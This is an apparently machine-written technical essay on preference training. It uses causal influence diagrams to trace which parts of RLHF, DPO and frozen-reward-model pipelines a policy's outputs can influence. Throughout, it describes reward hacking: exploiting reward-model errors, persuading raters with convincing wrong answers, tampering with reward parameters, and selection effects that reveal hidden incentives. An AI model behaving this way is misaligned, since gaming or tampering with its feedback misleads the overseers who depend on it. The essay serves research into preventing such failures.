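# What a language model can influence in its own feedback: fixed preference data, frozen reward models and fresh human ratings

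## The parts of a feedback pipeline and how to trace influence through them

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of its outputs are better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to write from a large body of text. They use it because most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an excellent one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models, which were trained this way. Human labelers compared the models' outputs on prompts that users had submitted, and the developers used those preferences as the reward signal for fine-tuning OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3.

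In a feedback loop, a model writes outputs, people or other models judge them, and training on those judgments changes the model. To understand how a model could game its training, we need to know which parts of this loop its outputs can change. They may change only the score an output receives, or also the rule that assigns scores, or even the people whose opinions the rule is based on. Training methods described in similar terms can differ on this more than those terms suggest. We can sort the methods using the formula for the policy that training aims at and a type of causal graph that shows where a decision-maker has a reason to exert influence.

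### From comparisons to a trained policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, written π. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution over outputs, where π(y | x) is the probability of output y. A label is a recorded judgment about outputs, usually which of two answers is better.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on good examples of the task. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers to each prompt, human raters mark the one they prefer, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

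Getting from verdicts to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every output has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, gives 90%. The gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. It can be large for a trivial improvement that everybody notices and close to zero for a serious error that raters rarely notice.

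Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)) over the labelled pairs. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

The reinforcement learning phase then looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

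The average is over prompts and outputs sampled from the policy. The reference policy π₀ is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own outputs; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on outputs that π₀ rarely produces. The number β sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

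This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average over π of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. The reward can now move inside the logarithm, which gives log[π / (π₀ · exp(r/β))]. The denominator need not sum to one over all outputs, so divide it by its sum, Z(x), and take log Z(x) outside as a separate term. What remains is the KL divergence between π and a new distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and since a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, the best policy is that new distribution:

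π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is one. This formula is still the standard starting point, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates it in the same form. A real network only approximates the optimum. Developers usually train it with a reinforcement learning algorithm because text comes in discrete units, so they cannot differentiate the objective directly.

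An output that the reference policy never produces has a probability of zero in the optimal policy, however high its reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises the scores but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the addition cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities.

The derivation also treats r as a fixed function. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that only the policy term in the objective depends on the policy, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed for a given prompt and output. Fixing r simplifies the algebra, but it also assumes that the policy's outputs don't affect the reward function during training. If an output could change the reward model's weights, or the opinions of the people whose labels shape those weights, r would depend on π and the formula would no longer describe the optimum.

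### Four answers to one question

As an example of the formula, suppose a user asks a question with one right answer, and the policy has only four possible replies. A is correct, B is wrong, C is a string that no person would write in reply, and D is wrong but convincing. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.48, and C and D 0.01 each, and β is 0.5. Raters who compare A with B prefer A 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, correspond to a reward gap of ln 1.5, about 0.405.

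Dividing the optimal probability of A by that of B makes Z(x) cancel, and the odds of A against B come to

(0.50 / 0.48) · exp(0.405 / 0.5) ≈ 1.04 · 2.25 ≈ 2.34

Dividing the gap by 0.5 doubles it, which squares the 1.5. A policy that initially gave A and B almost equal probability therefore ends up giving A about 70% of the probability they share, a more uneven split than the raters'. The figure would be 61% with β = 1 and above 98% with β = 0.1, so a weak enough penalty can turn a mild preference among raters into near-certainty in the policy.

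These odds hold whatever rewards C and D receive, but the probabilities of C and D depend on those rewards. If both scored the same as B, they would keep about 0.6% each, with A at 69.2% and B at 29.5%. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e², about 7.4. C would be as likely as B if its reward were 1.94 higher than B's, which is the gap the Bradley-Terry model assigns when raters prefer an answer to B 87% of the time. Comparisons between A and B contain no information about whether C or D should get such a reward. Their rewards depend on how a given method scores outputs that raters have rarely or never compared.

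### Causal influence diagrams

The formula shows where a policy ends up if r stays fixed. To find out whether it does, we need to know what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to show this. A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its arrows form no loops, with three types of node. Decision nodes represent what an agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it maximises and have no outgoing arrows, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and a path is a chain of such arrows.

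One example is a system that recommends posts in order to collect clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. It also affects users' opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The designers accept the direct effect but don't want the one through opinions, because stirring users up with emotional posts may make it easier to get clicks from them later.

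An optimal decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive on a node X if it has reason to influence X as a way of changing the quantity it maximises. The formal definition compares total utility with a counterfactual utility, which is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under an alternative decision while everything else responded to the decision actually taken. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected values of these two utilities differ, given what the decision-maker observes. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a blog post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives a simpler explanation using two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it through everything else. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

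The diagram alone is enough to find where such incentives are possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. This means the decision must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first condition with chess. A chess program would gain a great deal from its opponent's immediate resignation, but if no move can bring that about, the prospect does not affect its play. Similarly, a policy cannot change labels that raters finished before training began, even if different labels might benefit it.

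A graph "admits" an incentive if some assignment of numbers to the graph produces it. A missing path therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on that node, whatever the numbers. A path that is present shows only that an incentive is possible, because effects along it might be too weak to matter or might cancel out.

The same paper also shows how a designer can remove a path of influence. The designer rewards the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it keeps delivering content that people want. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the posts had any effect. The redesign closely resembles a reward model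 that developers train in advance and then freeze, meaning that they stop updating it while the policy trains.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. They do not show how strong an incentive is, they are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time, and whoever draws one must already know the causal structure. That knowledge is easier to get here than in most fields, since engineers design the pipeline and know most of its connections. The restriction to a single decision is a bigger problem. According to the blog post, the single-decision test is safe when no other mechanism adapts to the change under consideration. When one does adapt, behaviour can differ from what the graph implies. The post's example is an actor-critic system, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) learns to score them. Because the critic keeps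 adjusting to actual rewards, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the environment and collect reward, although it has no such incentive by the single-decision criterion. The test therefore suits a frozen reward model well, but it needs more caution when the reward model is retrained on new labels, because retraining adds a mechanism that adapts.

For preference training, the natural decision node is the policy's output for one prompt, and the natural utility node is the quantity the update increases. If one output can affect another output's score, it makes more sense to treat the choice of the whole policy as the decision.

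### Six places where influence can land

People often say that a model might "influence its reward". The phrase covers at least six different things.

| Node | What it is | What a change there looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | The stored verdicts on outputs | Different pairs, or different winners, on file |
| Choice of outputs | Which outputs get a score at all | The policy writes A more often and B less often |
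| Score | The number that one output receives during training | One output earns more than another |
| Scoring rule | The function from outputs to scores, such as a reward model's weights or an AI judge with its instructions | The same output earns a different number than before |
| Rater's judgment | What a human rater concludes about one particular output | A rater takes D to be correct |
| Rater's standards | The lasting beliefs and preferences a rater brings to every output | A rater comes to prize confidence over accuracy in all answers |

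(An AI judge is a language model with instructions to grade or compare outputs.)

In the standard RLHF pipeline, the main chain of arrows runs from standards to judgment to labelled data to the scoring rule to the score. The choice of outputs affects this chain at two points, since a rater's judgment depends on which output the rater reads, and a score depends on which output the rule scores. Some methods leave out part of the chain. If a human grades each output directly during training, judgment leads to the score without a reward model.

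Each node in this graph has a date, and ignoring the dates can make the graph appear to contain a loop that isn't there. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model produced the answers in the labelled pairs before reinforcement learning began. The arrow into the raters' judgment therefore starts from the outputs of an earlier model. The policy now in training may have started from that model and may write very similar text, but it cannot affect judgments the raters have already made.

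The distinction between a score and the scoring rule causes the most confusion. When the policy swaps one output for another, the score may change while the rule stays the same. Training is supposed to work this way, but this is also how a policy comes to exploit a flaw in the rule. If a reward model happens to give C a very high score, a policy that starts writing C raises its score without altering the reward model. A policy with access to the file that holds the reward model's weights could instead edit the file so that B scores higher from then on. Both are called "influencing the reward", but write-protecting the file would prevent only the edit.

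A rater's verdict can likewise change without a change in the rater's standards. A rater who falls for D has made a mistake about one answer and may value accuracy as much as ever. That rater will reverse the verdict after seeing a good refutation, whereas a rater whose standards have shifted would still prefer answers like D even knowing all the facts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training and interfaces meant to change the preferences people express without changing their underlying reward function. In that work the experimenters influence the raters to get cleaner data, and no policy is involved. But the method relies on the fact that people's verdicts can change while their values stay the same, and a persuasive output could change verdicts in the same way.

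A claim that a model can or cannot influence its reward is close to meaningless unless we specify which node in the pipeline we mean, because it may be true of the score and false of the scoring rule. Influence is also not bad in itself. A policy that learns to write A instead of B changes its outputs and therefore its score, which is the purpose of training.

### Paths that training does not credit

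A causal path in the world creates an incentive only if the training update credits the policy for effects along it. Suppose an output puts a rater in a generous mood, which raises the scores of the next ten outputs. If the update pairs each output only with its own score, those ten scores don't make the first output more probable, so the policy has no training incentive to cheer the rater up for the sake of later ratings. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that an agent's incentives depend on the causal graph in which training makes it optimal, which may have fewer arrows than the graph of the world.

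*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides experimental support for this. In its toy problem, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers raises the current error, but it also shrinks the variance of the other number at the next step and so lowers the later error. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the learner only on its current error, did not produce this strategy. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains several learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners could then adopt the strategy to a high degree, although the task and the loss were the same. This happened because the outer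 loop ranked learners by their error at the end of an interval, so its selection reflected the delayed effect, which the gradient descent updates did not.

The paper describes the incentive as present all along, hidden from gradient descent and revealed by the outer loop. It also lists changing human preferences as one way a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance. Anyone who infers incentives from the inner training algorithm alone should worry about missing some. A developer who trains a dozen candidate models and keeps the one with the best ratings is running an outer loop by hand. It is unclear whether selection that weak would reveal much, and a toy problem cannot settle the question.

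Researchers can also withhold credit on purpose. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned reward for valid, correct tests but nothing extra for thorough ones, so writing easy tests made the later reward easier to get. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did poorly on high-quality held-back tests. MONA credits each step only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Models trained this way got lower measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests. The model's tests affected its code's score in both conditions, which differed only in whether the test-writing step received credit for that later score.

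Under the paper's theorem, a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or later rewards, but it keeps one on the current reward, including the overseer's approval. It therefore still has a reason to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. If the overseer's approval depends on how earlier actions actually turned out, delayed effects influence the reward again through that approval, and the researchers found that the multi-step exploit can then return.

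Farquhar and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that a policy can still systematically change part of the world as a side effect after training stops crediting it for doing so. They argue that removing the incentive is safe only if that part of the world is stable, meaning that unintended changes to it are unlikely to do harm. They hypothesize that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. Whether the standards of a rater who reads one model's answers all day are equally stable is an empirical question that can't be settled with a causal diagram.

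## Direct preference optimization on a fixed set of comparisons

In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers collect all the labels before training begins. The policy then learns from the stored pairs, without a separate reward model and without generating any outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to seek the same policy as reinforcement learning with less computation. When they had models summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

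### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation takes the formula for the optimal policy, π = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z(x), and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In this form the equation gives the reward function for which a known policy would be optimal. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute for text. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels:

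r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

DPO puts the right-hand side above in place of the reward difference in the loss that developers use to fit a reward model. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is the average over the stored pairs of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Computing the loss for each pair takes four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy, all for answers already in the dataset. Training updates only the policy's weights.

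Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π/π₀) the implicit reward, written r̂. They prove that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. For any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and this difference affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but real networks cannot represent every distribution.

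The gradient of the loss shows what each update does. For one pair it is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

Training moves in the opposite direction, which pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(...) sets the strength of the push. At the start π equals π₀, so every implicit reward is zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. It shrinks to 0.1 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is ln 9 above the rejected one's and grows to 0.9 when it is ln 9 below, so the push is strongest for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can make the model degenerate.

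### Where the arrows run

The causal graph of a DPO run is short:

earlier model's answers → raters' judgments → stored labels → loss ← policy's probabilities

Raters' standards also affect their judgments. The arrow from the policy's probabilities goes directly to the loss, without passing through a label or a rater. The policy's own outputs do not appear, because training never samples any.

DPO maximises the negative of the loss. No path from the policy to this quantity runs through the labels, the judgments or the standards, so by Everitt and colleagues' criterion DPO gives the policy no incentive to influence them. The single-decision test is also valid here, because only the policy adapts during the run, while the labels, the reference policy and β stay fixed.

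A model's outputs can still affect whether it is kept if developers compare several finished models and choose the one with the best outputs. This selection is an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues studied, and the gradient updates within each run do not account for it.

### The implicit reward is the policy in other units

The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", suggests an objection. If the policy is its own reward model, every update changes the reward function, so the policy would have more control over its scoring rule than one trained against a frozen reward model.

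Once π₀ and β are fixed, r̂ and π determine each other, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit. r̂ therefore changes with every update to π. If we draw r̂ as a separate node, the graph has a path from the policy through r̂ to the loss, and it even admits an instrumental control incentive on r̂. This path does not give the policy an additional kind of influence, because changing r̂ is the same as changing π.

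Changing r̂ doesn't make a good score easier to get, so corrupting it would gain the policy nothing. The loss depends on the gap between two answers' implicit rewards, and the stored label determines which should be higher. If the policy gave B an implicit reward far above A's, the stored labels would still favour A and the loss would rise. The policy also cannot raise the implicit reward of every answer at once. Because its probabilities must sum to one, the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's outputs is always one, so raising the implicit reward of one answer requires lowering it for others.

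The implicit reward is a poor guide to what the policy will write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph. The preferred route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model built on the same network. But the model generated no correct cycles. Since r̂ depends on the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, an answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a high implicit reward and still almost never appears.

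The objection would apply if developers used r̂ to label new outputs and trained on those labels, but that procedure has a different graph.

### Answers from an earlier version of the same model

In the standard recipe, the policy starts training as an exact copy of the model that wrote the labelled answers. The feedback is therefore on the policy's own outputs only until the first update, although researchers often describe such data as on-policy. That description doesn't apply to every dataset, since Rafailov and colleagues used stored pairs written by an unknown language model for their dialogue experiments.

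Suppose the earlier model wrote D, the wrong but convincing answer, and a rater preferred it to A. The new policy then learns from that recorded label to favour D. The earlier model's output influenced the label, but that model's training was over when it wrote D, so no update rewarded it for persuading the rater. The new policy learns the rater's mistake but cannot cause another, because its own outputs would reach a rater only in a further round of sampling and labelling. Developers should still worry about this kind of influence because it biases the data, even though it gives the policy in training no incentive to persuade.

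### What the labels leave open

In the four-answer example from the previous section, with β still at 0.5, suppose the fixed dataset compares only A and B, never C or D, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. Averaged over many labels, the DPO loss is −0.6 log σ(z) − 0.4 log σ(−z), where z is the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The loss is lowest when σ(z) = 0.6, which makes the odds of A against B about 2.34, the same as the optimum for reinforcement learning.

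The loss fixes nothing else. Every policy with this ratio has the same loss, however much probability it gives to C and D:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 48% | 1% | 1% | 0.693 | 0 |
| RLHF optimum if C and D score the same as B | 69.2% | 29.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.673 | 0.08 |
| DPO with a separate adjustable weight for each answer | 68.8% | 29.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.673 | 0.07 |
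| Most probability on C | 7.0% | 3.0% | 89% | 1% | 0.673 | 3.8 |
| Most probability on D | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1% | 98% | 0.673 | 4.4 |

Although the derivation began with a KL penalty, the penalty does not rule out the last two policies, because the optimal policy depends on the reward function and the labels leave most of that function undetermined. The policy in the last row is exactly optimal for a reward function under which raters would prefer D to B about 99% of the time. That reward function is absurd, but it is consistent with all the labels.

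Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that the loss places one constraint on two probabilities. In their example, the winner must be 20 times as likely as the loser, so probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the constraint, as do 0.004 and 0.0002. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with three answers in which raters split evenly between the first two. One policy that minimises the loss gives each of those two answers a probability of 0.5, and another gives the third answer a probability of 1.

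Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the labelled answers. If some unlabelled answer has a reward at least as high as the labelled ones, an optimal policy for that objective gives each labelled answer at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. When we minimise the loss, we cannot tell which of the two objectives we have solved.

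In practice, the outcome depends on how updating some answers changes others through the network's weights. If each answer had its own weight, an update on A and B would leave the weights of C and D unchanged, and C and D would end up near 0.9% each, as in the third row. Language models share their weights across all answers, so C and D move too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on 64 prompts. A single step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of unlabelled answers with a similar meaning, while unrelated answers hardly moved. With many pairs, the updates interfered with one another, which the paper suggests is one reason preferred answers can lose probability.

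Some of this spillover favours answers like C, the string that no person would write. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a simplified policy that depends only on how often each word occurs. DPO moves this policy's probability away from the preferred answer and towards sequences made up only of the words that best separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. This happens without the policy generating such a sequence for scoring or any rater approving one.

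### Preferred answers that lose probability

Training can reduce the loss while making the preferred answers less probable on average, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The loss can still fall as long as the probabilities of the rejected answers fall faster. When a pair has only one label, there is no stopping point, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio between the two answers' probabilities grows. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, regardless of the preferred answer's probability.

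Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer even in a very simple setting. In each run, they trained one of three models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. They tested each pair with ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. Not every case was harmful. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to variants such as "yes".

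This happens because a language model stores a vector for each word, and in this setting a DPO update makes other words more likely to the extent that their vectors align with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what they share. The difference may then have little to do with the preferred word's meaning, and it can point towards a word that means the opposite.

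For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. They summed the vectors along each answer, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They scored every pair in public preference datasets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with similar scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

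In their most worrying experiment, they had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model marked which answers were refusals. When only one answer was a refusal, the researchers labelled it as preferred. Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs still lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts.

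The geometry explains why the model became less safe after safety training without assuming that it gamed the process, and the graph rules out the kind of gaming that needs a path to the feedback. Someone who knew only the result might still suspect resistance or gaming. The remedy also fits the geometric explanation. Refusal rates rose when the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Adding a loss term that directly rewards imitating the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

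A fall in the probability of preferred answers is not always harmful. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on preferred answers first, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues note that the average log ratio for these answers then approximates a negative KL divergence, which must fall as the policy moves away from its starting point. In their experiments, summary quality at first improved as the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only after a certain point. Razin and colleagues likewise think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct preference methods.

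### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation normally means that a policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its outputs gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in policies trained against a separate reward model. DPO never scores the policy's outputs, but their quality can decline in much the same way.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of the penalty strength β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, win rates rose and then fell. In runs with a weak penalty, quality peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model did worst, while the largest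 showed little or no decline under IPO. The curves were fitted well by a formula from the work on explicit reward models, in which quality follows d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants.

GPT-4 only evaluated the outputs, so its verdicts could not affect the updates. Those verdicts are an imperfect but reasonable measure of quality. In the original DPO study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% to 70% of comparisons involving DPO's summaries, depending on its instructions, and the humans agreed with each other on 65%.

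Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to how much of the policy's behaviour the labels leave undetermined. They tested the explanation by training a small network on sequences of choices with a single labelled pair. All three methods lowered the probability of both labelled sequences and moved a substantial share to sequences outside the data. They also found almost no relationship, among models of the same size, between how accurately a policy's implicit reward ordered the labelled pairs and how good its summaries were. A policy that fits a few comparisons well and drifts everywhere else would produce this pattern without exploiting anything, though we might also expect accuracy and summary quality to diverge during training if the policies were exploiting the implicit reward as a score.

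Pipano and colleagues followed the decline for longer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare it with the untrained original. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Among preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Replacing the KL penalty with one designed to resist displacement kept the win rate at about 51% throughout. Stopping after one pass would have avoided the drop in win rate, but neither method had clearly improved on the original model by then, so the experiment is better evidence of how DPO fails than of how to fix it.

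*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In its example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. If the dataset mostly compares the first answer with the third, raters rightly favour the first. The policy can only fit their preference by raising θ, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. The average reward ends up lower than it started. Reinforcement learning on the true reward could not lower the average in this way, because it would take the rewards of all three answers into account.

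A large language model has far more weights than this toy policy, but it also has far more possible answers, so it cannot represent every reward function either. The outcome depends on how often each pair was compared. Developers decide this when they collect the data, and the policy cannot change it.

With a fixed set of comparisons, the model's new outputs are not labelled, so errors in them go uncorrected. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the advantage of repeated DPO on new outputs to the separate preference model that it adds. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores the model's own samples. When β was low, DPO often failed to follow the required output format on unfamiliar test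 cases. Under GRPO, every malformed output earned a reward of −1, which pushed the policy back towards the format. DPO doesn't sample outputs during training, so its loss directly penalises malformed outputs only if they appear in the stored pairs.

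## Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them, so the policy's outputs affect its training in a way they don't under DPO. Because the reward model is frozen, the policy can find mistakes in the reward model's scoring but can't create new ones.

### The loop and its graph

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The updated policy then answers the next batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that uses PPO, with a KL penalty computed against the reference model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used 64 prompts per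 step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 307,200 scored answers over 600 steps.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict it. RLOO, the method in those experiments, uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO uses the average for the whole group of answers, including the one being scored, and divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation.

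Two chains of arrows meet at the score:

policy → outputs → scores → next update of the policy

raters' standards → judgments → labels → reward model's weights → scores

The policy's outputs determine which texts the reward model scores and the scores they get. The causal diagram has no arrow from the outputs to the reward model's weights, the labels or the raters, because these were all in place before the first training step. The policy can therefore have an instrumental control incentive, by the graphical criterion in *Agent Incentives*, on anything in its outputs that affects the score, but not on the weights, the labels or the raters.

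PPO's critic adapts to the policy during the run, but it learns from the frozen reward model's scores and cannot change them. The policy therefore cannot raise its scores by influencing the critic. A badly fitted critic only makes the policy updates less accurate.

### Exploiting an error and changing the rule

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward parameters that developers implemented from the ones they intended. In these terms, a policy exploits an error when it writes an answer that the implemented parameters score higher than the intended ones would. The paper defines reward tampering as an agent altering the implemented parameters or interfering with the feedback that trains them. This definition excludes "gaming" an unchanged reward function.

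To exploit a frozen reward model's errors, a language model needs only the ability to affect its scores through its outputs, and training depends on that ability. Each update judges quality only through the score, so it reinforces an overrated answer in the same way as a better one.

In the example with four answers, suppose the reward model wrongly scores C, the string no person would write, two points above B. D, the wrong but convincing answer, scores the same as B, and A keeps its lead of 0.405. With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies C's probability by e⁴, or about 55. After rescaling, C rises from 1% of outputs to about 25%. The table shows the results for three penalty strengths. It sets B's reward to zero and generously assumes that C and D are really as good as B.

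| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average score | Average true reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 48% | 1% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 57.1% | 36.5% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 52.1% | 22.2% | 25.3% | 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 7.7% | 1.5% | 90.8% | under 0.1% | 1.85 | 0.03 | 3.9 |

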